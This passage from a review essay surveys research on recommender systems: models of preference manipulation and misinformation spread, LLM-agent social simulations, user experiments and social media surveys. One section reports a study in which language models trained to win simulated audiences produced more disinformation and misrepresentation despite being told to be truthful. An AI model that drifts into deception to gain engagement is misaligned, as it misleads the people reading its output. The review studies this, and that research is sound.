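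A real platform would have to rely on the learned model of its users. In a test that did so, the model's estimates still ranked the penalized recommender well above the unpenalized one, but they overestimated the unpenalized recommender's combined score, at 7.2 when the true figure was 3.4. The benchmarks can also be too strict, since someone who comes to love jazz because of a good recommendation has moved away from both, and the penalty would discourage that change too.

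The causal argument for induced preference shifts is sound, but it establishes only that an algorithm can gain by changing users' tastes if recommendations change tastes, some tastes produce more engagement than others, and training rewards later engagement. In simulations, standard training methods find such gains, but researchers designed the simulated worlds to contain them. The claim that deployed recommenders do the same is a conjecture. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much recommenders manipulate preferences in practice, and they acknowledged choosing a setting in which their algorithm would act on the incentive to change preferences.

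### Learning from people who make the same mistakes

A model of beliefs can measure whether a feed brings people closer to the truth, because beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong. In *Feed for Good?*, Risco and Lleonart-Anguix (2024) consider a platform whose users each start with an estimate of an unknown quantity, such as how well a vaccine works. People with similar backgrounds and sources tend to make similar errors. Everyone posts an estimate, reads a feed, and then makes a decision that should be as close to the truth as possible.

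Users enjoy reading posts but dislike disagreement and misstating their own view. In equilibrium they post honestly. They do not choose how long to scroll. After each post, the chance that they read another depends on how pleasant the visit has been, not on whether they learned something useful. The platform earns money for every post read, so it tries to minimize disagreement. If all errors have a variance of 1 and two users' errors have a correlation of ρ, the expected squared difference between their posts is 2 − 2ρ. The platform therefore starts each user's feed with posts from the people whose errors are most correlated with theirs.

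People learn little from agreement of this kind. Someone who averages their own estimate with nine others reduces the variance of their error from 1 to 0.1 if the errors are unrelated, but only to 0.91 if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.9. Risco and Lleonart-Anguix prove that learning shrinks to zero as a platform grows, because the platform can find ever closer matches for each user while the number of posts a user reads stays limited. With a random feed, their stand-in for a chronological one, users on a large platform keep learning.

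They also argue that users get more similarity than they would like even if they don't care about learning. In their analysis, a user who knows their own estimate expects a squared difference of 1 − ρ² from another user, and so would be as happy to read their exact opposite as their double. This step appears to be mistaken. The formula gives 1 for two independent errors with a variance of 1 each, but their expected squared difference should be 2, which is what the platform expects. With that correction, users and the platform agree on which posts are pleasant to read and differ only because the platform ignores learning. The result about large platforms does not depend on this step.

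The correction matters more for one of their remedies, a feed that ranks first the user whose errors are most opposed to the reader's. If two people's errors are exactly opposite, their estimates average to the truth, so the reader can learn it from a single post. Risco and Lleonart-Anguix find that on a large platform this feed causes users no loss from disagreement, but under the corrected formula, someone with exactly opposite errors is the least pleasant person to read. They accept that real users might ignore such a post.

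Personalization can also help people learn, even when the platform selects for similarity. In an example with four users, the first user's errors correlate at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 with those of the second, third and fourth. The similarity feed shows this user the second and third, which reduces the variance from 1 to 0.58. A random feed that happened to show the third and fourth would reduce it only to 0.68. The second and third users both resemble the first but have little in common with each other (a correlation of 0.3), so together they provide more information. On a large platform such combinations become rare, because everyone in the feed is nearly identical.

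The platform in this model has no competitors. Risco and Lleonart-Anguix expect a different outcome if people could follow their friends from any platform, as they can phone someone on another network. Platforms could then compete only on how well their feeds served users, which in this model includes helping them learn. This assumes that people consider their long-term interests when choosing a platform, even though they don't consider those interests when scrolling.

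### Sharing out of sight of critics

People also decide which claims to pass on, and they may hesitate if someone is likely to object. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius (2024), in *A Model of Online Misinformation*, study a platform that chooses who sees whose posts. An article with a left-wing or right-wing message reaches one user, who can share it, ignore it or dislike it, which means publicly disagreeing with it. If they share it, their contacts face the same choice. Everyone knows how reliable the source is, but not whether this article is true. Someone who shares it receives

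*u* if it is true, or −*c* if it is misinformation, + κ × reshares − *d* × dislikes

where κ is the value of each reshare and *d* the cost of each dislike. Ignoring the article earns nothing. Disliking it takes some effort and pays off only if it is misinformation. The platform wants as many people as possible to share, and it does not care whether the article is true.

In one example, half the users lean left and half lean right. A right-wing article has a one in three chance of being true, but users on the right put the chance at 43% and those on the left put it at 20%. Let *u* and *c* equal 1, and let a reaction from the entire platform be worth 0.5, positive or negative. A right-wing user then expects to lose 0.14 on accuracy by sharing the article (0.43 − 0.57).

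If only the right sees the article, reshares from half the platform add 0.25, so right-wing users share it. If everyone sees it, dislikes from the left cancel out the reshares from the right. Right-wing users then face the expected loss of 0.14, so nobody shares it. The platform therefore hides the article from the left. Right-wing users know that the article is probably false, but they also know that nobody who sees it will call them out.

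With a more reliable article, the platform connects the two sides instead. If the article has a 60% chance of being true, people on the left put the chance at 43%, and everyone is willing to share it as long as others do. Separating the two sides would then only halve the audience. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the platform maximizes segregation below a certain threshold of reliability and connects everyone above it. The threshold rises when society is more polarized or the article more divisive, so more articles circulate in filter bubbles. The result assumes that users settle on the equilibrium with the most sharing and that the platform can identify their politics fairly precisely.

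### Fact-checks that backfire

Removing some misinformation can make the rest spread further, because people trust what remains. In the same example, half of all users see a misleading article when there is no moderation. If a regulator removes 20% of misinformation, the platform keeps the two sides apart and the expected audience falls to 40% of users. If the regulator removes 40%, the remaining articles are credible enough for the left to share, so the platform shows them to everyone, and the expected audience for a misleading article rises to 60%, higher than with no moderation. Removing 60% brings it back to 40%.

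Showing users where a claim comes from so that they can check it can fail in a similar way. Suppose each user has a 3/16 chance of spotting misinformation. The platform can pass an article through two people in turn before showing it to everyone else. The rest assume that two checks have made it safe, and they share it unless they spot a problem themselves. On average, about 54% of users share a misleading article, compared with half before. When users' checks are accurate enough, however, they work better than equally accurate removal, because many people examine the same article independently.

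These results depend on people caring about accuracy. McLoughlin and colleagues argue in a *Science* study that misinformation spreads by exploiting outrage, which casts doubt on that assumption (described in Iyer, 2024, *Researchers Consider the Relationship Between Misinformation, Outrage, and the Sharing of Content*). If people share outrageous articles whether or not they believe them, fear of correction deters them less. The platform would then have less to gain from hiding such articles from critics, and the articles might spread widely without a filter bubble.

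Acemoglu and colleagues also follow one article at a time. *Endogenous Attention and the Spread of False News (Extended Cut)* (2024) instead models how the mix of stories on a platform affects how much attention people pay and what they share, which in turn changes the mix. Two platforms with the same users and rules can end up with different amounts of false news because of what people happened to share early on.

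### How much depends on personalization

In *Ranking for engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026) model a loop in which popular items rank higher and so become more popular. Giving more weight to likes and shares raises engagement, but it also increases misinformation and polarization, even if everyone sees the same ranking. Personalizing the ranking increases polarization further. As a remedy, they consider taxing social interactions, which would make it less profitable for a platform to weight them so heavily.

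*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) varies personalization and the rewarding of engagement separately in a simulated ranking. Personalization had the strongest effect on polarization, while rewarding engagement made extreme content more visible. Polarization here means divergence in what people click on, which may happen without any lasting change in what they believe. Personalization may matter less for misinformation. In *Agent-Based Exploration of Recommendation Systems in Misinformation Propagation* (2025), a simulation in which false news is assumed to be more engaging, misinformation spread most under a popularity ranking that was the same for everyone.

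Showing everyone the same thing can also have unpredictable effects on opinions. *On personal recommendations in social networks* (Grünter, Johansson and Fontan, 2026) presents a model in which how far a recommendation sways people depends on their prior beliefs, in line with confirmation bias. Broadcasting a single message can leave opinions in either of two stable states, depending on where they start. Recommendations tailored to each person can steer opinions more reliably, even when the sender is unsure how easily people are swayed. Whether this is an improvement depends on who chooses which opinions to promote.

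These models give a platform little guidance on what to change. Li and Gao point out that economic models such as Acemoglu and colleagues' treat the algorithm as an abstract policy, so they cannot show which part of a real recommender spreads misinformation.

One-sided news also doesn't necessarily divide people who know it is one-sided. In *Learning from Shared News*, Bowen, Dmitriev and Galperti study people who receive equally good information first-hand but also learn from friends, some of whom share only selected items. Their beliefs can drift apart permanently, but only if the information is poor enough and people misjudge, even if only slightly, how selective their friends are.

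## Simulations with artificial users and creators

Simulations can drop many of the simplifications that proofs about recommenders usually depend on, such as identical users or a single round of play. They can include a hundred creators who revise their work thousands of times, and they can test ranking rules that no company would risk on its customers. But the results depend on how the artificial users and creators behave, which researchers either program in advance or, more recently, leave to a language model.

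Recommenders learn from clicks that their own earlier recommendations influenced. Chaney and colleagues (2017) simulated this feedback loop in an early study, *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. They found that, compared with an ideal recommender that knew everyone's tastes, the loop made users' choices more alike without a matching gain in how much users benefited.

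This result depends on how one measures similarity. Chaney and colleagues compared each user with the one the algorithm currently rated most similar, so the pairs changed whenever the algorithm retrained. When *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) instead paired users by their true tastes, not every recommender made behaviour more alike than the ideal one did.

### Auditing a ranking model before launch

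Hron and colleagues, whose exposure game appeared earlier, suggest that platforms simulate creators' responses to a new ranking model before releasing it. They tried this with film ratings from 943 MovieLens users and listening data from 13,698 LastFM users. After training standard rating models on these data, they added 10 or 100 simulated creators. The creators all moved at once, each taking small steps in whatever direction raised its exposure fastest, until they stopped moving.

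At best, this procedure finds a local equilibrium, in which no creator gains from a small change, though a large one, such as switching from jazz to metal, might still help. The crowding under heavy exploration described earlier appeared at a temperature of 1 in both datasets. At 0.1 and 0.01, only small groups of creators ended up together. Hron and colleagues suspect that some of these groups are a by-product of the method, because once two creators land on the same point, it moves them in the same direction at every step and they can never separate.

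The researchers also checked for gender bias by comparing how well the best available item matched the typical man and the typical woman, according to the model's predicted ratings. On MovieLens, the bias toward men was larger when the model's vectors had 50 numbers instead of 3. With one of the two types of rating model, it was also clearly larger than in the original film catalogue. On LastFM, creators were rewarded for music closer to that of male artists when the vectors were longer. A likely reason is that a more expressive model lets creators target an audience more precisely, and most of the audience is male (about 71% on MovieLens). But predicted ratings can be wrong, so the audit doesn't show that women would enjoy the new content less.

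### A social network of language-model agents

*Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) simulates a network of 500 users who write posts, unlike the creators in the exposure game, who are points in space with no opinions. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini makes the users' decisions. Each user has a persona with an age, income, party, religion and interests, drawn from the American National Election Studies, a survey of US voters. At each of 10,000 steps, one user can post about a news story, repost something or follow someone. Users see ten posts at a time, five from accounts they follow and five from strangers, with a preference for posts that have many reposts.

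Three familiar problems appeared. About 92% of follows were between users on the same political side. The top 10% of users had 75–80% of all followers, and 10% of posts received 90% of reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1% of the variation in follower counts.

Larooij and Törnberg argue that these problems do not require a ranking algorithm. Users discover new accounts through reposts and may then follow them, so partisan reposting builds a partisan network. But their basic platform chooses half of each feed by popularity. The chronological version, one of six changes they tried, is a better test of their argument because it shows the newest posts from strangers instead of the most popular.

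| Version | Most followers | Most reposts | Main effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic platform | 203 | 243 | |
| Chronological feed | 56 | 57 | Much less inequality, but partisans gained an advantage |
| Demoting popular posts | 132 | 121 | Less inequality |
| Boosting the other party's posts | 188 | 181 | Little change |
| Boosting empathetic, reasoned posts | 168 | 180 | Less advantage for partisans, slightly more inequality |
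| Hiding follower and repost counts | 190 | 169 | More following and reposting, otherwise little change |
| Hiding biographies | 192 | 200 | Little change |

With a chronological feed, the Gini coefficient for followers fell from 0.83 to 0.51 (0 means everyone has the same number of followers, and 1 means one user has them all). Users still followed people on their own side just as much, and the link between partisanship and popularity grew stronger. In this simulation, ranking by popularity causes much of the inequality but not the political sorting. This is evidence against blaming ranking alone for echo chambers, although ranking plays a larger role here than Larooij and Törnberg conclude.

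Boosting empathetic and reasoned posts reduced sorting the most, but it only raised the share of follows between the two sides from about 8% to 13%. Boosting the other party's posts failed because users saw them but mostly kept engaging with their own side.

Larooij and Törnberg describe the measured effects as upper limits, because they made each change more extreme than a real platform could. But the simulation doesn't reward users for being popular, so they have no incentive to learn what a new ranking rule rewards. If real creators adapted to the rule, its effect could be larger or smaller than in the simulation.

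### Training language models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained artificial creators to adapt to an audience. They used two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different personas, who chose between two versions of each text. El and Zou then trained each model to write more like the winning versions. In a second form of training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The table gives the results for this second form. Another language model judged which texts were harmful.

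| Task | Model | Wins against untrained version | Harm measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales pitches | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Campaign statements | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Campaign statements | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| News posts | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
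| News posts | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Both models also produced more populist rhetoric in campaign statements and more encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts. These changes occurred even though the models were instructed to be truthful. The audience sees the posts but not the article, so it can't penalize a model for making things up. In one example, the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote that 80 people had died.

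The study's best-known result, a 188.6% rise in disinformation alongside a 7.5% gain in engagement, applies only to Qwen's news posts. Llama's posts became more popular while their disinformation fell by more than a quarter, so posts can gain popularity without becoming more deceptive. The study's summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different forms of training. For either model, misrepresentation rose by three or four pitches per thousand.

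There is some evidence that the gains carry over to people. El and Zou showed human participants pairs of product descriptions, one by the trained Llama model and one by the untrained model. Participants preferred the trained model's version in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. El and Zou did not run this test for campaign statements or news posts.

El and Zou's models trained once on a fixed set of choices, whereas real creators keep adapting as their competitors adapt. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated 20 rounds of adaptation to a language model that ranks documents, in six areas such as retail, news and debate. In each round, a statistical model identified the five features, such as length or number of citations, that best distinguished the top-ranked documents. A second language model then rewrote about 29% of the other documents to make them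 more like the top-ranked ones.

A third language model judged quality. At first, documents that resembled the winners tended to be slightly better than the rest. This link weakened in all six areas, most for general web questions, where the correlation fell from 0.20 to about 0.10. When documents moved toward randomly chosen features instead, the correlation changed much less, so rewriting alone does not explain the decline. The documents did not generally get worse, and they became barely more alike. The weaker link between a winning style and quality is what one would expect when creators copy the style without the substance.

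### Whether artificial users behave like people

Language-model agents reproduce some broad patterns of social media, such as political clustering and a few accounts with most of the followers. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) reviews this work and notes that the agents have trouble reproducing toxic behaviour and varied content. This is a serious gap for research on feeds, which is often about hostility.

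In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested language models against three months of records from 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. Given each user's history, the models had to predict what that user did next. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.55 overall. The simulated users were too active, too polite and too similar to one another. In several of the models described earlier, the risk that users will leave is the main limit on clickbait. A simulation whose users rarely lose interest would underestimate that limit.

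Agents may also recognise the experiment. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) warns that a model may reproduce a social phenomenon because its training data included sociology textbooks that describe it. When the researchers redesigned earlier simulations to prevent this and other problems, some of the reported phenomena did not hold up. Highly unequal networks still formed, which gives some support to Larooij and Törnberg's finding of inequality.

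Small changes in the wording of agents' instructions can affect a simulation's results more than the design of the platform. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had pairs of agents play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they both cooperate. GPT-5.2 agents told to be strategic cooperated 98% of the time when the instructions were written as a plain paragraph, but 23% of the time when the same instructions were written as a bulleted list.

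The same team simulated a social network of 100 agents and measured how strongly they interacted with people who shared their views, on a scale from −1 to 1. Switching the personas from bullet points to prose lowered this measure by 0.194 for GPT-5.2, while changing the number of recommended posts, which is a real design decision, moved it by only 0.001. After the switch to prose, the agents still posted, replied and reposted at almost exactly the same times, but they chose the same person to respond to only 55% of the time. Two of the other three models showed no significant change in how strongly agents interacted with like-minded people, so researchers can learn little about one model by checking another.

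Ye, Cao and colleagues argue in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) that policy recommendations need the strictest checks of this kind. Larooij and Törnberg repeated their basic simulation with two other language models and saw the same broad patterns, but their comparison of the six changes needs the same check. Their review of the field, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), found that researchers had paid too little attention to validation. Some researchers avoid the problem by leaving language models out. For example, *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure on the Visibility* (2026) simulates 1,000 agents with identical behaviour, so any differences between them must come from the recommender and the network.

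### Predicting what happens on a real platform

*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) compares a simulation with an earlier experiment in which Yu and colleagues nudged YouTube's recommendations toward news. The simulation showed feeds of 40 real posts from X to 13,835 LLM agents and replaced two or four of the posts with news. Each percentage point of news added to the feed raised news's share of engagement by 1.33 points when two posts were replaced and by 1.11 points when four were. Among people on YouTube, the increase was 1.36 points.

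The match is limited evidence that the simulation is realistic, because someone who responded to posts at random would produce a figure of 1, and any simulation whose agents had a mild interest in news would come close to matching. The absolute effects also differed in size.

Placing the two news posts first and third in the feed produced seven times as much engagement with news as inserting them at random. But even with an ordinary feed, 70% of the agents' engagement went to the first three of 40 posts. People also favour the top of a feed, but they scroll through it, whereas a language model receives the whole feed as one long text and may give the beginning too much weight. Li and colleagues therefore advise caution about the size of this effect. As a stronger test, they suggest making predictions with the simulation first and then checking them in an experiment on people.

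The closest thing to such a prediction comes from a food recommendation platform. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) describes a simulator whose agents have daily schedules, budgets and moods. The researchers used it to re-create 55 past A/B tests, giving each agent only information from before the test. Its estimates of how many pages people would visit tracked the real results better than those of earlier simulators. The researchers then used it to choose settings for a live recommender. Users viewed 58.9% of items with these settings, compared with 52.1% with the original system and 53.5% with settings chosen by a standard accuracy measure. Their satisfaction scores were also higher.

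Training on real behaviour seems to help agents predict what users will do. In *AlignUSER* (2026), which used the same 55 tests, GPT-4.1 without special training predicted a user's exact next action about 22% of the time, while the trained agents did so more than 50% of the time.

These results show that a simulation can predict how users respond to a recommender in the short term, but not that it can predict equilibrium effects, because the A/B tests used as the benchmark do not measure how creators adapt.

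## Laboratory experiments and surveys of users

Platforms can't easily tell from their own data whether people behave like the strategic users in the models described earlier. Someone may "like" a song because they enjoy it, because they want more songs of that kind, or both. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem by varying what they told people about an algorithm without changing how it chose songs.

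### An experiment with a music player

The researchers recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or gave extreme results. Each participant used a custom music player for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player picked songs at random from hits in 16 genres, whatever the participants did. Because the music was on average the same across groups, differences between them came from what people had been led to believe.

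The experiment varied two of the participants' beliefs. The researchers told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about what music the general population likes. Then, before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song. They told a third group nothing about how it worked. A naive user, who only reacts to each song, would behave the same way in every group.

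People who had heard that likes and dislikes mattered used those buttons on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who had heard that listening time mattered. In their summary, Cen and colleagues report this as 1.9 times as much use, though these averages give a ratio of 1.8. The group that heard nothing was about halfway between, so both beliefs made a difference.

Expecting personal recommendations led participants to click like or dislike 3.6 more times, skip a song in its first five seconds 3.0 more times and click the player's other controls 6.9 more times. They also spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some enjoyment to show the algorithm more of their tastes, as strategic users do in the models.

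The evidence on listening time is weaker. People who know that an algorithm tracks how long they listen should stay longer on songs they want more of and leave the rest sooner, so their listening times should vary more. Their times did vary slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

### Whether participants were being helpful

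Someone who hears that likes matter may press the button because they think the researchers want them to. Cen and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that this explains their results. Each participant saw only one description of the study's purpose, so they could not easily guess that the researchers would compare people who expected recommendations with those who didn't. Participants also changed behaviour that their instructions never mentioned. For example, those who had heard about listening time used the like and dislike buttons less. The response also varied with age. When they expected recommendations, people under 35 mainly skipped more songs, while older people mainly pressed more buttons. This last reason is the least convincing, because only the difference in skipping was statistically significant.

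Some general evidence also suggests that participants' wish to please researchers is a small problem. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, manipulated what participants in eleven classic tasks believed the researchers wanted. They estimated bounds on the effect that averaged 0.13 standard deviations.

One result fits the theory of strategic users less well. If people press "like" to get better recommendations, learning that likes matter should most influence those who expect recommendations. Cen and colleagues found no clear sign of this, which they call surprising. People who train their Spotify account every day may have done the same in the experiment out of habit, even with nothing to gain. But the data don't rule out that they were just following what sounded like a hint.

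The effect of expecting recommendations is better evidence of strategy. Expecting them led people who used music services more than once a week to give 4.7 extra likes and dislikes, compared with 1.5 for everyone else, presumably because frequent listeners care more about getting good recommendations. But the researchers had told participants that they were testing an algorithm that would try to learn their preferences, which may have made some of them more diligent.

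The experiment measured average effects, so it does not show how many people behaved strategically. It also did not test whether anyone got better music by doing so. Participants were told what the algorithm took into account, while users of real platforms have to guess. In the models, users generally know how the platform will interpret their clicks. If real users guess wrong, they may distort their behaviour and gain nothing.

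Cen and colleagues point out that a new algorithm may get more likes in an A/B test because its recommendations are worse and users are trying to correct them. This is a problem for platforms, which usually conclude from such a result that people prefer the new algorithm.

### What people report doing on real platforms

After the listening sessions, participants answered an open question about whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them. About 47% clearly described doing so, 28% did not, and the other answers were ambiguous. These figures are rough because Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and the 47% is an average with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples, such as liking a song to get similar ones, which may have prompted people to agree.

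One participant said they clicked "like" on a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted to hear similar bands. Another said they leave the room while YouTube videos play, to stop the algorithm from pigeonholing them. Some people avoid liking songs they enjoy so that their feed won't fill up with the same artist, and others use private browsing or keep several accounts. Users therefore do exaggerate and avoid in the ways Haupt and colleagues' model describes, though these answers don't show how often.

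Fedorova and colleagues, who model users boosting niche books for other readers, also surveyed 100 people on Prolific, a site that recruits research participants. Thirty-two said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. Even if the 100 were a random sample of all users, the true share could be anywhere from about 23% to 41%. Having done this at some point is also very different from joining a coordinated campaign.

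A survey by the consultancy MTM produced a much higher figure. According to Decision Marketing's *Social media fans direct algorithms to a different beat*, 94% of regular users had taken action to manage what their feeds show them. That description would include muting an annoying account, which requires no theory of how the algorithm works.

Asking people how well they understand algorithms would not identify those who act strategically. Chung (2026) explains in *Confident kids, cautious elders* that younger people are more confident in their understanding than older people, but not more knowledgeable. In the music-player experiment, participants over 35 also adapted to what they had heard about the algorithm.

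### The price of leaving alone

While strategic users try to improve their feeds, other people may wish the platform would disappear but keep using it because everyone they know does. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, looked for such people among more than 1,000 US college students in the summer of 2023.

They first asked TikTok and Instagram users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else stayed. To encourage honest answers, they explained that a computer would generate an offer, and that students selected for the study would receive it only if it was higher than the amount those students had asked for. Suppose four weeks of TikTok are worth $50 to someone. Asking for $80 would not raise the computer's offer, but it could make them miss a $60 offer they would have gladly taken.

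The second question was the same, except that the researchers would also have offered all the other participating students at the university money to leave. In the third, students chose between everyone, including themselves, leaving together and everyone staying. Those who preferred that everyone leave then stated how much they would pay for this, and the rest stated how much they would need to be paid to accept it.

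| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Need $55 | Need $47 |
| Leaving when others have also had an offer | Need $39 | Need $37 |
| Everyone leaving together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

Economists usually measure the value of a free app by how much users would have to be paid to quit while others stay, which makes both TikTok and Instagram look very beneficial. But part of that payment compensates users for being left out. The average TikTok user would need $55 to quit alone but would pay $24 to have everyone quit, including themselves. Being the only one without TikTok is therefore $79 worse for them than nobody having it. For Instagram, the difference is $53.

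Users disagree a lot, which the averages do not show. The median Instagram user would have to be paid about $10 to accept everyone leaving, so the average is negative only because those who want Instagram gone feel more strongly. Students who did not use TikTok would pay $65 on average to have others leave it.

The researchers also asked why people kept using a platform they wished everyone would leave. Fear of missing out was the main reason for 76% of Instagram users and 40% of TikTok users, according to Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues' policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026).

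### Two kinds of trap

In a 2023 version of the study, Bursztyn and colleagues called the trap a coordination failure and illustrated it with a game between two identical people. The table below fills in that game with the later TikTok averages, in dollars. Each cell lists the first person's payoff first, and both payoffs are set to zero when neither person uses TikTok.

| | Second person uses TikTok | Second person leaves |
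|---|---|---|
| **First person uses TikTok** | −24, −24 | 39, −79 |
| **First person leaves** | −79, 39 | 0, 0 |

If both use TikTok, each has a payoff of −24, and either one would drop to −79 by quitting while the other stayed. Both using it is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though both would be better off if neither used it.

With these numbers, each of the two does better by using TikTok whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If both agreed to leave, either could gain 39 by returning while the other stayed away, so the agreement would need enforcement, for example by a ban. In a coordination game, agreeing to leave would be enough, because both leaving would also be an equilibrium and neither would want to return. Bursztyn and colleagues accept in the later version that helping people to coordinate may not be enough.

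Which game students are playing depends heavily on the figure of 39, which comes from students who imagined that others on their campus had been offered money to leave TikTok. Not everyone would accept the offer, and the rest of the world would still be on the platform. An empty platform would be worth much less. If it were worth less than nothing, for instance because it took time to use and offered little in return, both students leaving would be stable after all. A campus that gave up TikTok might therefore need rules to keep people off it, while a whole country might not.

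In either game, people can be trapped even if they have full self-control. To avoid being left out, real users may also stay on a platform that the users in Kleinberg and colleagues' model would quit.

### How far to trust the valuations

The mass deactivation never took place, because the researchers had promised to carry it out only if they recruited more than two thirds of the students at a university, and they never reached that threshold. The panel they recruited from included only about 7% of undergraduates at the average university in the study. Instagram users put the chance of a mass deactivation at 45% on average, and Bursztyn and colleagues concede that their approach may come close to deception. Even if the deactivation had gone ahead, a single randomly chosen student would have decided for everyone. The answers about everyone leaving were therefore close to hypothetical, and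 students risked almost nothing by exaggerating. In the study's defence, students who thought the mass deactivation more likely did not value the platform more highly than the others did.

Selection may also bias the results, because only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part in a deactivation study, and those who refused probably like the platforms more. The Instagram survey provides a partial check, because both groups said whether they would rather live in a world without Instagram. Of those willing to take part, 57% said they would, compared with 39% of those unwilling. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 47%, so selection explains only part of the measured discontent.

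The gap between the first and third questions could also come from how the answers were measured, because only the third question let people give a negative value. To check this, Bursztyn and colleagues assumed that everyone who would leave on their own without being paid valued the platform at −$210, the lowest possible figure. Under that assumption, people still needed an average of $38 to leave TikTok on their own and $19 to leave Instagram.

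A general dislike of phones or technology companies does not explain the results either. The researchers ran the same experiment with map apps, and on average students still valued the apps highly when everyone would lose access together. Only 5% would prefer a world without them.

It is less clear which platform is the worse trap. Among TikTok users, 60% would pay for everyone on campus to leave the platform, compared with 46% of Instagram users, but only 33% of TikTok users would prefer a world without their platform, compared with 57% of Instagram users. A four-week break on one campus may appeal to people who would not want to lose TikTok for good. The sample consists of students, most of them women, who may depend more than other adults on what their peers do.

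The policy brief argues for restricting design features, including algorithmic ones, that make people afraid of missing out. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because it varied who would be on the platform without changing the feed. A student who isn't on Instagram might feel just as left out if its feed were chronological.

### Choosing between feeds

In a 2026 poll, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones, according to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*. But among the heaviest social media users, 44% preferred algorithmic feeds and 38% preferred chronological ones.

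Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), an article from late August about YouGov's data, suggests that heavy users adapt to the algorithm and even learn to appreciate it. But the figures would fit equally well if people who already like what an algorithm shows them spend more time on social media as a result. Age could also explain some of the reversal if the heaviest users tend to be young. In an earlier YouGov poll, adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds by 51% to 30%, while older adults preferred chronological ones by 57% to 16%. A poll that followed the same people as their use changed could help separate these explanations.

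The answers also depend on how the question is asked. When another YouGov poll asked about each kind of feed separately, 76% of Americans thought chronological order was a good idea and 48% thought the same of algorithmic order. At least 24% must therefore have approved of both, an overlap that can't be measured by asking people to choose one. These polls also don't show how people would feel after using their chosen feed for a few months.

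Asking users about particular posts comes closer to measuring regret. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one and found that users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected. This supports the models in which engagement and user welfare diverge. But someone can be indifferent to a tweet without regretting the time they spent on it, and the result does not show that anyone tried to stop reading and failed.

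Self-reports are especially unreliable about self-control. Some of the students in Bursztyn and colleagues' study said they stayed because of addiction, but more cited fear of missing out. People who find it hard to stop may prefer to explain their behaviour as a social necessity, or may not know the real reason. Researchers could test self-control better by asking people in advance how long they intend to scroll and then recording how long they actually do.

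## Field experiments on real feeds

Field experiments test changes to the real feeds of randomly chosen users, whereas polls and laboratory tasks rely on what people say or what they do in an artificial setting. The best-known field experiments come from a collaboration between Meta and academic researchers during the 2020 US election.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts. The chronological feed did not measurably change their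 political attitudes or affective polarization over the three months.

Other experiments in the project had similar results. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* describes one that removed reshared posts and another that showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources. Neither had a detectable effect on opinions or polarization.

### Emergency changes during the experiment

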